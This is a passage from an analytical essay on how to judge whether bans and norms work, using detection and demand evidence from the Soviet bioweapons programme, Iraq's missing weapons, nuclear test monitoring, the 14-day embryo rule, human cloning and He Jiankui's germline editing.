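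The world knew about the outbreak within a year but lacked firm public evidence of its cause for more than a decade. A detection probability has to cover both noticing an event and establishing its cause, because a violator who cannot hide the event may still offer an innocent explanation. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, which made it credible that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

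People who had worked in the programme revealed its full scale. Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director, defected to Britain in 1989, in late October according to Leitenberg or in March according to Zilinskas. Britain and the United States demanded in March 1990 that the Soviet government close the programme, and their leaders and officials raised it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. In 2014, Leitenberg wrote that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, so nobody could tell whether the work had ended.

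In 1978, the public record contained no established violation of the treaty. Applying a detection probability of 0.8 at that time would have been a serious mistake. The chance of exposure also depends on how long a programme has run. A secret programme with a 4 per cent chance of exposure each year has about a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden for 17 years, which is roughly how long the Soviet programme ran between the treaty's signature and Pasechnik's defection.

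Nobody can estimate that 4 per cent reliably from past cases, because a programme that nobody ever exposed would be missing from the sample. Historical averages therefore tend to make detection look better than it is.

Soviet officials had the opposite problem with the United States, which ended its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles. Zilinskas reports that a Soviet delegation toured the former American facilities in August 1972 and that its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists recalled briefings at which the KGB told them that the American work continued. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never located any such work, because there was none. Until mid-1971, the Americans used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this may have strengthened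 an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the false reports did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Western intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes and later overestimated them, and the first mistake helped to cause the second. The *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, an official American inquiry, describes a November 1990 assessment that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. Analysts made this judgement because they had not detected a formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a far more advanced programme than any intelligence organisation had suspected.

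Analysts still remembered this humiliation in October 2002, when the American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories to make them, and probably held up to 500 tons of chemical weapons. All of this was wrong. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear capability after 1991, no stockpiles of biological agents and no substantial chemical stocks.

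United Nations inspectors had unusual access in Iraq before the 2003 war. From 27 November 2002 until the inspectors left on 18 March 2003, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The commission's head, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council (2003) that it had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes.

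In UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), Blix accepts that banned items might still exist, since Iraq had not accounted for many of them. But he says nobody was justified in concluding that an item existed merely because it was unaccounted for. Poor bookkeeping or undocumented destruction could leave the same gaps in the records as hidden weapons.

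According to the WMD Commission, many analysts in Washington had instead required evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some treated contrary information as a sign of further concealment. The clearest case involved aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for enriching uranium, although they had the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved".

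The law of likelihood shows where this reasoning went wrong. Inspectors were practically certain to find no weapons if Iraq had none, but they might have found some if it had them. Finding none therefore can't be more probable if the weapons exist than if they don't. If concealment is perfect, finding none isn't evidence either way.

Yet finding nothing can feel like confirmation, because it raises the probability that the weapons are well hidden. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that the weapons exist. If they do, the analyst thinks Iraq is equally likely to have hidden them well, giving inspectors a 10 per cent chance of finding them, or badly, giving inspectors a 90 per cent chance. When the inspectors find nothing, the probability that the weapons exist falls from 90 to about 82 per cent, but the probability that they exist and are well hidden rises from 45 to about 74 per cent.

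| Hypothesis | Before the inspections | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, hidden well | 45% | 74% |
| Weapons, hidden badly | 45% | 8% |
| No weapons | 10% | 18% |

The failed search should make the analyst more confident that Iraq has hidden its weapons well, but it lowers the overall probability that Iraq has any weapons from 90 to 82 per cent. The probability that it has none has almost doubled, from 10 to 18 per cent. An analyst who looks only at the first row will miss this and think the search supports the theory that Iraq has weapons.

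The example also shows why the inspections persuaded so few people who had made up their minds. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons should still have been 64 per cent sure after a search with an 80 per cent chance of finding them found nothing. The WMD Commission criticizes analysts for letting the hypothesis that Iraq had kept some weapons become a presumption, which led them to accept weak evidence. It does not blame them for starting with that hypothesis, given Iraq's record of deception. Almost all the information on mobile biological laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Clonaid's false claims of cloned babies also showed that positive reports need checking as much as an absence of reports does.

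Rumsfeld accused the other side of a similar fault. In January 2003, after inspectors had reported no "smoking gun", Rumsfeld (2003), in *DoD News Briefing*, complained that observers had seized on that statement. He said that if the inspectors had found something, people might have argued that inspections were working and needed more time. He had a point, because people who would recommend the same policy after either result are not using the inspections to decide. But whether to continue inspections was a separate question from whether Iraq had weapons, and the two results could not both support the same answer to the second question.

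### Nuclear test explosions

Nuclear tests are much harder to hide than biological research, because even an underground explosion shakes the earth. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for a worldwide network to detect them. The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 supporting laboratories. Of the stations, 170 record seismic waves, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also measure radioactive gases. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of the stations are running.

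The designers of such a network can measure its detection probability without waiting for anyone to break the rule. Earthquakes and mining blasts of known location and size happen constantly, and seismologists can check how many their instruments record. A committee of the US National Academies judged in 2012 that the network could detect explosions well below one kiloton anywhere in the world, unless the tester muffled them. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

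North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, was a real trial of the monitoring network. The explosion was smaller than a kiloton and the network was little more than half built, but over 20 of its seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. The xenon mattered because seismic waves can show that an explosion happened but cannot by themselves prove it was nuclear.

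North Korea tested again in September 2017, and the network reported no nuclear test over the next eight years. If *d* is close to 1 for unmuffled explosions of a kiloton or more, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.37 such tests a year. Between 1945 and 1996, states carried out more than 2,000 tests, or about 40 a year. At that rate, a month without a test would have been fairly unusual, and eight years practically impossible.

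The rate of nuclear testing therefore certainly fell, but it is unclear how much the treaty contributed. The Cold War had ended, the countries with the largest arsenals had already learned a great deal from testing, and computer simulations took over some of the work. Forty tests a year was the rate in an earlier period. Nobody knows what the rate would have been after 1996 without the treaty, and a worldwide network of sensors cannot measure that.

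A lack of seismic signals is also evidence only against explosions above a certain size. On 13 May 1998, India announced that it had set off two explosions of less than a kiloton, and seismologists searched their records and found no signal from them. An explosion is even harder to detect if it is muffled by a large underground cavity. In 1966, American scientists exploded a small nuclear device in such a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the seismic signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid rock.

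The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, including those so small that the network would probably miss them. In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not keeping to this zero-yield standard. He published no evidence, and Russia denied the claim. The absence of a signal could not settle the dispute, because the network might well have missed an explosion of a few tons.

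## Ability and demand: embryo culture and human cloning

Even perfect monitoring does little to show whether a rule worked if nobody was able to break it or nobody wanted to. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory is useful for studying ability because for decades nobody could have broken it, and then scientists suddenly came close. Reproductive cloning is more useful for studying demand, because scientists have become steadily more able to clone a human being while the people who once announced plans to do so have stopped discussing them publicly.

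### The 14-day limit

In 1978 Louise Brown became the first child born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Scientists could now study human embryos in a dish, and governments had to decide how long an embryo could be kept alive for research. A US government ethics advisory board proposed a limit of 14 days in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock endorsed it in 1984. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* recounts that a British act of 1990 made it a criminal offence to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

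The limit was set at 14 days because the primitive streak, a structure that marks the beginning of the body's layout, appears at about that age. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet a single individual. The Warnock committee also noted that the nervous system starts to develop at around 17 days, and subtracted a few days to be sure that no embryo could feel pain. But *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) argues that the limit was a political compromise and did not reflect a firm view of when an embryo gains moral status. Almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has adopted some version of the limit, in law or in guidelines.

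At first the 14-day limit stopped nobody, because embryos could not be kept alive in the lab for that long. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* notes that in 1979 scientists still found it hard to keep embryos alive at all, and two weeks seemed more than enough. According to *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (Greely, 2022), for most of the next four decades nobody could keep one alive for longer than about seven days. That is roughly when an embryo would attach to the womb.

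In 2016 an American team and a British team reported new methods that took embryos well past this point. Both ended their experiments at day 13 or 14 and gave the limit as their reason. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* explains that the law required the British team to stop, while the American team was following an international norm.

Proposals to relax the limit followed. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines are influential worldwide, listed longer culture as prohibited in 2016 and removed it from that list in 2021. *Human embryo research*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, reports that the new guidelines recommended meaningful public engagement to inform changes in regulation. In 2022 Greely proposed allowing research through the first four or five weeks, a period from which scientists can rarely obtain miscarried or aborted embryos. Peng,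 Lv and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also addressed changes to the limit that year, in *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* (2022).

In 2024 Britain's regulator of embryo research, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), recommended extending the 14-day limit, arguing that science had advanced since 1990. It proposed 28 days, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, recommended 30 days. Scientists could then study how the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes. Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a time limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce it. The limit remains 14 days until Parliament acts.

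### What compliance with the limit shows

British scientists had no way to break the 14-day limit for the first 26 of the 36 years they could be said to have obeyed it, so exposure in those years was zero. Even the ten years since 2016 may overstate exposure. Chan thought that growing embryos past day 14 was probably possible by 2018, but expected most of them to fail soon afterwards without signals from the womb. Scientists can't easily find out how long an embryo would last, because the limit forbids the experiment that would settle the question.

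The evidence that the limit now has an effect is fairly good. Two teams named it as their reason for stopping. In a briefing earlier in 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported that researchers were destroying embryos at 14 days because of the law and no longer because of technical constraints. The limit may also prevent legal work. Sarah Norcross, director of the British charity Progress Educational Trust, says it dissuades researchers from projects that even approach 14 days. The teams' stated reasons are not conclusive, because a team whose embryos were already dying on day 13 might prefer to cite an ethical rule. Norcross and the scientists who want an extension also have an interest in describing the limit as a real obstacle.

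The American team's decision is the more interesting of the two because no criminal law required it. A norm was apparently enough, though journals and funders may have helped because they would not have wanted to be associated with a breach. But this was one decision by one team, made while the whole field was watching.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the Oslo ethicist Anna Smajdor says the 14-day limit had little if any effect on scientists while embryos could not be cultured for longer, and that scientists began to ask for an extension once it seemed feasible. She wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". Other scientists quoted there welcome the longer limit. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute notes how little anyone understands about development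 between days 14 and 30.

In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson accepts that feasibility is not enough reason to change the law, but thinks it requires people to ask whether they should change it. Chan similarly argues that a limit can let people examine what lies beyond it before deciding whether to move it, and thinks that policy in a contested area should be open to revision.

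The requests for an extension are evidence that scientists wanted to do what the limit forbids. The years since 2016 are therefore more informative than the years before, because researchers with a motive and probably the means asked for permission instead of going ahead. But the requests are also evidence against the idea that a rule adopted early, while it is easy to accept, will hold later. The limit was uncontroversial among embryologists until it began to restrict their work, and it came under pressure within a few years after that.

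If Parliament moves the limit to 30 days, the old limit will have delayed research on the third and fourth weeks of development for as long as scientists have been able to do it, which is at most about a decade so far. The old limit will have failed if its purpose was to keep scientists from ever experimenting on embryos with a primitive streak. But it may have succeeded long before it stopped any experiments if its purpose was to make the public comfortable with research on younger embryos, as Chan's account suggests. A 30-day limit might also stop no experiments at first, if embryos in culture die by day 20.

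### Embryo models as a substitute

Some of the research that the limit prevents may have moved to a substitute. Scientists can grow structures that mimic an early embryo from human stem cells, without sperm or egg. Chan points out that such a structure has no day zero from which to count 14 days. The stem cell society's 2016 guidelines tried to include any structure with the potential to become a human organism, but nobody can tell whether a structure has that potential without letting it develop.

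Britain's existing rules do not cover these models, and scientists there follow a voluntary code that two organisations published in 2024. In Australia, an interpretation of the law that treats the models as embryos has effectively halted the research, according to the Nuffield Council's briefing. The contrast suggests that a rule's effect depends heavily on what it covers. It is unclear, though, how much of the British work moved to models because of the 14-day limit. Models would be attractive even without the limit, because scientists can make them from stem cells and do not need donated embryos.

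### How cloning became possible

In cloning, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a cell, such as a skin cell, from the animal they want to copy. The egg then has to reset that cell's DNA to the state of an embryo's DNA, and it usually does this badly. Dolly the sheep was the one success from 277 such eggs, 29 of which became embryos that the team transferred to ewes. *Towards Practical Conservation Cloning* (Novak, Brand and colleagues, 2025) gives the success rate as 0.36 per cent of eggs or 3.4 per cent of transferred embryos.

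Primates were much harder to clone. By 2002, when the US National Research Council published its report *Scientific and Medical Aspects of Human Reproductive Cloning*, scientists had cloned sheep, mice, pigs, goats and cattle, but attempts with monkeys had failed. Cloned primate embryos divided a few times and then died. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported stem cells from cloned human embryos, but by December 2005 investigators had shown that the work was fraudulent.

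Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon used more than 15,000 monkey eggs before it obtained stem cells from cloned monkey embryos in 2007, Greely reports. It never produced a baby monkey. In 2013 the same group cloned human embryos and made stem cells from them, using a recipe that included caffeine. The method was surprisingly efficient, producing one line of stem cells from one donor's 15 eggs and a second line from another donor's five, according to Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning*. The cells it cloned came from a fetus and a baby. By 2014 a Korean team had done the same with cells from men aged 35 and 75, according to Scientific American's *Stem Cells Made from Cloned Human Embryos*.

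Cloning an embryo that yields stem cells is still far from cloning a child. A member of Mitalipov's group said in 2013 that the team would publish an explanation of why its method could not clone people. But in January 2018 a group in Shanghai announced two cloned macaques, Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. Mu-ming Poo, one of the group's scientists, said that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, "is now broken" (Greshko, 2018, *Monkey Clones Created in the Lab. Now What?*), but added that the group had no intention of cloning humans. Both monkeys were cloned from the cells of a fetus, and none of the clones from adult cells survived.

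Further work from Shanghai was only partly encouraging. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) describes five monkeys cloned from the skin cells of a 16-month-old male. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the standard method, tried on rhesus monkeys, a related species, produced one live birth from 484 embryos. That infant died within a day. The team found that the clones' placentas were abnormal, so it put the part of a cloned embryo that becomes the body inside the outer layer of an ordinary IVF embryo, the layer that becomes the placenta. One of the monkeys produced this way was healthy and more than two years old when the team wrote its paper.

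| Monkeys | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births | Alive when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, from fetal cells | About 80 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 2019, from a young adult's cells | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024, rhesus, standard method | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024, rhesus, with a replaced placenta | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two experiments together, 86 surrogates had 22 pregnancies and seven live births. If human cloning worked at the same rate, a person who wanted one cloned child would need about 12 surrogates and could expect about three pregnancies, two of which would fail. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it leaves out both the 2018 attempts with adult cells and the rhesus monkeys.

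Human cloning therefore became possible in stages. From 2013 a determined clinic could have put a cloned embryo into a womb, and from 2018 it would have had some reason to expect that a child might result. An observer judging whether bans prevented births should count years of exposure from 2018 at the earliest, but 2013 is a more reasonable start for judging whether they prevented attempts.

### Greely's puzzle as a test of timing

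Announcements of plans to clone someone were most common when cloning was impossible. Their number can be compared across the whole period since Dolly because people can announce a plan without being able to carry it out.

The physicist Richard Seed was among the first to say he would clone a human, but he seems not to have acted on it. Two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, promised a clone within two years. Both later said they had started pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. The Raëlians, a religious group who said aliens had told them to clone humans, founded a company called Clonaid about three months after the news of Dolly. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. It never allowed independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy, and few people believed it.

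| Period | What scientists had achieved | Announced plans to clone a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2004 | Clones of several mammals, but no monkeys | Seed, Antinori, Zavos, Clonaid |
| 2005–2012 | Stem cells from cloned monkey embryos | Zavos, until about 2008 |
| 2013–2017 | Cloned human embryos | None known to Greely |
| 2018–early 2020 | Live cloned monkeys | None known to Greely |

If the announcements had reflected a serious wish to clone people, held back only by technical difficulty, they should have become more common after 2013 and again after 2018, but they had stopped. Greely adds that the laws changed little over this period. Most countries that banned reproductive cloning had done so before the announcements of the early 2000s.

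Any explanation for why there are no human clones has to fit this pattern. Something that stayed the same throughout can't by itself explain why announcements stopped, and something that began in 2018 can't explain why there were none in 2014.

### Possible explanations

*Law.* The laws were already in place when people were announcing plans, so they are unlikely to be the whole reason the announcements stopped. The UN's 2005 declaration came at about the time they stopped, but it was not binding. The law did sometimes interfere with the cloners. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped work at Clonaid's laboratory in West Virginia, even though Congress had passed no ban and critics said the agency was stretching its powers. Clonaid then moved to the Bahamas, so the immediate result was displacement.

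However, an unchanged law can have more effect as technology improves. In 1998 a man who announced that he would clone a human was in little danger of prosecution, because he couldn't do it. A doctor who said the same in 2019 might have been announcing a crime that the police could expect to happen. Serious cloners would therefore have had good reason to keep quiet as the technology improved, and this weakens the end of announcements as evidence that attempts stopped. He Jiankui, whose prison sentence Greely mentions as a possible deterrent, kept his work on gene-edited children secret.

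In 2002 the National Research Council thought that some organisations might attempt human cloning if the United States did not ban it, and that a legal ban with substantial penalties was much more likely to deter them than a voluntary moratorium. Congress did not pass a ban in the years that followed, and nobody has confirmed an attempt. This counts slightly against the view that only a federal law could have prevented one. But it is a poor test of what such a law would have added, because several states had their own bans and the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over human cloning nationwide.

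*Danger.* The risks of cloning can explain why so few people ever wanted to clone a child, but not why those few stopped announcing plans to do it. The National Research Council called human cloning "dangerous and likely to fail". Many cloned animals died late in pregnancy or soon after birth, and surrogates also faced serious risks, so responsible doctors had good reason never to try. But the danger was at least as great in 2001, when representatives of three organisations that planned to clone humans defended their plans at the council's workshop. Some said that animal results did not apply to humans, that better culture fluids would prevent most defects, or that tests could identify bad embryos in time. The council answered that many defects appeared too late for an abortion and that the necessary tests did not exist. People who dismissed the risks in 2001 had no obvious reason to take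 them more seriously after healthy monkeys had been born.

*Loss of scientific interest.* In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that adult mouse cells could be turned into something like embryonic stem cells without any egg or embryo. Yamanaka and the American James Thomson did this with human cells a year later. Most laboratories that had wanted cloned embryos for medical research switched to the new method, and when Mitalipov succeeded in 2013 a fellow scientist was surprised that anyone was still trying. The timing of this explanation roughly fits, although most of the announcements had ended by 2004. Its main weakness is that Clonaid and the fertility doctors had never wanted stem cells. The switch would have affected them only indirectly, by leaving fewer skilled people for a rich client to hire. Some laboratories also kept the skill. *Cryopreserved Human Oocytes and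 Cord Blood Cells* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports making stem cells by human cloning in South Korea, and *Derivation of embryonic stem cells from cloned blastocysts* (Matoba, Kurotaki and colleagues, 2025) reports similar work with marmosets, which are small monkeys.

*Better ways to have children.* IVF and donated sperm and eggs were available before Dolly, so they can't explain why couples who cannot have children in the usual way might have lost interest in cloning after 2004. Scientists may one day make sperm and eggs from a patient's other cells, which would let infertile people have a genetic child of their own without copying anyone. The Nuffield Council's briefing cites a prediction that this is about seven years away. It might remove one of the main reasons for cloning, but it has had no effect on demand so far. Greely suggests that gene editing made cloning look dull, since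 parents could now hope for an improved child rather than a copy. But CRISPR, the method Greely has in mind, dates from 2012, several years after the announcements had faded.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui at the end of 2019, which may have frightened other scientists, but by then there had been no known announcements for about a decade.

In the years after Dolly, anyone who promised a human clone could expect worldwide publicity. Clonaid's refusal to allow tests and Hwang's fraud then made journalists and the public more skeptical. Zavos went on talking about cloning until 2008, but "people stopped listening", as Greely puts it. Of all the explanations, this change in fashion fits the timing best. It doesn't depend on any change in the laws or in what scientists could do, and it explains why announcements were most common when nobody could be expected to produce a clone.

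If the cloning announcements of 1997 to 2004 were mainly bids for attention, as the fashion explanation holds, they are a poor guide to the baseline rate of attempts, and so to how much the lack of clones shows. This makes it harder to show that cloning bans worked, because the announcements look like the best available evidence that people would have cloned children if they could. Some of the people involved were probably sincere, since Clonaid did rent a laboratory and the workshop speakers had private money. But a handful of sincere, incompetent groups would still imply a low rate of competent attempts.

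Greely doubts another comforting explanation, that the public has learned from experts that a clone would not be an exact copy of a person. Greely also lists people who might still be expected to want a clone, including grieving parents, ambitious young scientists, and billionaires in search of immortality. All these groups still exist, but the list is not evidence that anyone in them has looked for a clone.

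### Pets, livestock and polo ponies

Animal cloning offers some evidence about what people buy when the law mostly doesn't restrict them. Novak and colleagues count 56 species and subspecies that scientists have cloned to live birth or hatching. Companies in the United States, Argentina, South Korea, China and elsewhere sell clones of cattle, rodeo bulls, polo horses, camels for beauty contests, drug-detecting dogs and pets. The world's champion polo team has ridden cloned ponies for years. According to Greely, the markets are not huge but the firms survive.

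Novak and colleagues report that the first successful clone of an argali, a large wild sheep, was made by people who wanted it for illegal trophy hunting. Scientists had earlier tried to clone the species for conservation but produced no viable adult. The people who succeeded had a commercial motive and went ahead despite the law, and we know about the clone because they were found out.

Pet cloning is probably the closest parallel to cloning a child. Some owners of dead dogs pay for a copy even though a new puppy would cost far less, which suggests that they value a genetic copy for its own sake. If nobody had wanted cloned pets, that would have been strong evidence that hardly anyone would want a cloned child. The survival of a small market for cloned pets is much weaker evidence that there would be demand for cloned children.

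One reason is that most of the other animal buyers want a known set of genes for a purpose, and parents do not usually choose a child that way. A polo team clones a pony because it expects the copy to play well, and a farmer clones a bull to breed from it. Either can sell the animal if it disappoints them. A couple who lost a daughter might find a copy of her unbearable.

Failed cloning attempts also have different consequences in cattle and in humans. Cloned animals that survive their first weeks usually live a normal lifespan, according to Novak and colleagues, but many die before then, and published success rates average below 3 per cent. For a cattle breeder, a failed pregnancy is an expense. Better techniques have raised the rate for cattle from 7 to 23.6 per cent in some experiments, partly because breeders and laboratories could keep trying. Nobody could improve human cloning in that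 way without using many women as surrogates and accepting that some children would die or be born with severe defects.

Animal and human cloning therefore differ in more than whether they are banned. Even without any laws against it, human cloning would lack the cheap surrogates, the tolerance for dead newborns and the resale value that make animal cloning a business, so the number of cloned dogs doesn't show how many cloned children the bans have prevented.

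Requests for permission would be a more direct sign of demand. Embryologists began to argue openly for a longer limit soon after they could culture embryos to day 14. Cloned monkeys were a comparable breakthrough for reproductive cloning, but all the scientists Greshko interviewed about them called human cloning unnecessary and irresponsible at that time. The difference suggests that far fewer scientists want to clone a child than want to study a three-week-old embryo. But arguing for human cloning, unlike arguing for a longer embryo limit, could end a career, so some people who would like to see it may have decided not to say so. In that case, the norm against cloning has hidden some of the demand that one would need to measure to judge whether the norm worked.

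## Attempts and breaches: editing the human germline

People who want to edit the genes of future children have been much more open about it than anyone who may want a clone. Several have founded companies and raised money, and one scientist went ahead with the editing. Their successes and failures provide a kind of evidence about demand that was never available for cloning.

### The technique and the rules against it

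Doctors would edit an embryo during IVF. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes the usual plan, in which they inject an egg with sperm and CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. The cell repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair so that it rewrites the gene. If this works while the embryo is a single cell, every cell of the child will carry the change, including those that later make eggs or sperm. Ordinary gene therapy alters only some of a patient's cells, and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

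Scientists set the first conditions themselves. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers of a second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, still thought the risks too great for trials but said it was time to define a responsible path towards them. At a third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers found that both the safety evidence and the public debate were incomplete.

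American law has the same effect indirectly. A company that wants to test a treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it may normally begin if the agency raises no objection within 30 days. For about a decade, Congress has added a clause to each year's spending bills that forbids the agency to consider applications involving edited embryos. The law treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start. The clause does not restrict privately funded laboratory work, according to a Bloomberg article in Jewish World Review. It lapses unless Congress renews it, so opponents could end it by blocking a single renewal.

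Other countries usually rely on a ban. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and reported in 2020 that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 106 explicitly permitted it. Some rules are unsettled. South Africa's research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates raised concerns. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national consultation began this October.

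Patent holders restrain the field too. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses two of the newest editing tools, forbids its licensees to use them on the human germline.

The three societies that called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 cited safety, a lack of medical need, and social and ethical risks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. They estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade. The societies represent, among others, companies that develop ordinary gene therapies, which can cost $2 million a patient, while the embryo-editing start-ups hope to charge about $5,000 an embryo. These companies have a commercial interest in the matter, though that doesn't make the societies' estimate wrong.

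### He Jiankui

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. He recruited couples through an HIV support group in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells, so that the children would resist infection later in life. The couples did not need the edit to have healthy children, because clinics can already wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on HIV. He Jiankui told the Associated Press that his team had edited 16 of 22 embryos and used 11 embryos in six implantation attempts before one woman became pregnant with twins.

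The twins, whom he called Lulu and Nana, probably gained little. One had changes in both copies of the gene, but the other had a change in only one, which would not make her resistant. The team knew this before it transferred the embryo. None of the changes matched the natural variant that protects some people from HIV, so nobody could be sure what effect they would have.

Several American scientists knew something of He Jiankui's plan to edit embryos. Michael Deem of Rice University, his former doctoral adviser, said he was present when some of the couples consented. Stephen Quake of Stanford and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in 2018, and Mello replied that he would rather not hear more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford and Mark DeWitt of Berkeley later said they had heard of the plan and urged He Jiankui to drop it. As far as anyone has reported, none of these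 scientists warned the public or the Chinese authorities. Stanford investigated its own researchers and cleared them of misconduct.

He Jiankui intended to announce the births himself. He had hired an American publicist, recorded videos and given the Associated Press an interview. But he had also entered the experiment in China's public registry of clinical trials, where the journalist Antonio Regalado found it. Regalado's article appeared in MIT Technology Review on 25 November 2018, and the Associated Press confirmed the births within hours. Three days later He Jiankui defended his work at the Hong Kong summit, whose organisers called the work irresponsible.

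He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. It also convicted two collaborators and found that the group had forged ethics documents, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*. By then a second woman had given birth to a third edited child. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

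### Failure or survival

If the restraint was meant to prevent any such birth until the summit's conditions were met, it failed in 2018. Later compliance cannot undo that, because three children carry the changes and may pass them on. The failure was also worse than if one scientist had kept the work secret. A professional norm depends on colleagues to object and, if that does not work, to tell someone else, but the colleagues who knew about this work told no one, though some did object.

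However, one breach may not mean the restrictions failed, since few people would call the law against burglary a failure after one burglary. He Jiankui's breach led to a prison sentence, a stricter Chinese law and condemnation from most of the field. Eight years later, the birth of a fourth gene-edited child has not been confirmed. He had seemingly expected praise for his work, which no scientist could expect now.

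Those eight years without a reported birth are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose the restraint had no effect, an edited child was born once every three years on average, and half of such births became public. The chance of hearing of none in eight years would still be 26 per cent. With one birth a year, it would be about 2 per cent. The discovery of the first case is a poor guide to the chance of detecting another, because He Jiankui wanted the world to know, whereas a clinic selling the procedure to rich clients could do so discreetly.

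He Jiankui's sentence may also deter fewer people than it seems to. The court punished him for practicing medicine without a license, so a licensed doctor in a country without a ban would not risk a similar punishment. The sentence did not change his own ambitions either. By August 2025 he was free and vowing to resume his work, as Stein (2025) reported in *The quest to create genetically modified babies is getting a reboot*.

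The breach shows that the restraint does not prevent all attempts, but how many it prevents remains unknown. It also shows that at least one person was both able and willing to do what was forbidden, which has not yet been established for cloning.

### Attempts as evidence of demand

People who tried to edit the germline but did not get as far as He Jiankui are a better guide than his case to how many births the restraint might have prevented. A count of births misses those who were refused, moved abroad or gave up, but their attempts show that they wanted to go ahead, and they may also have said what got in the way.

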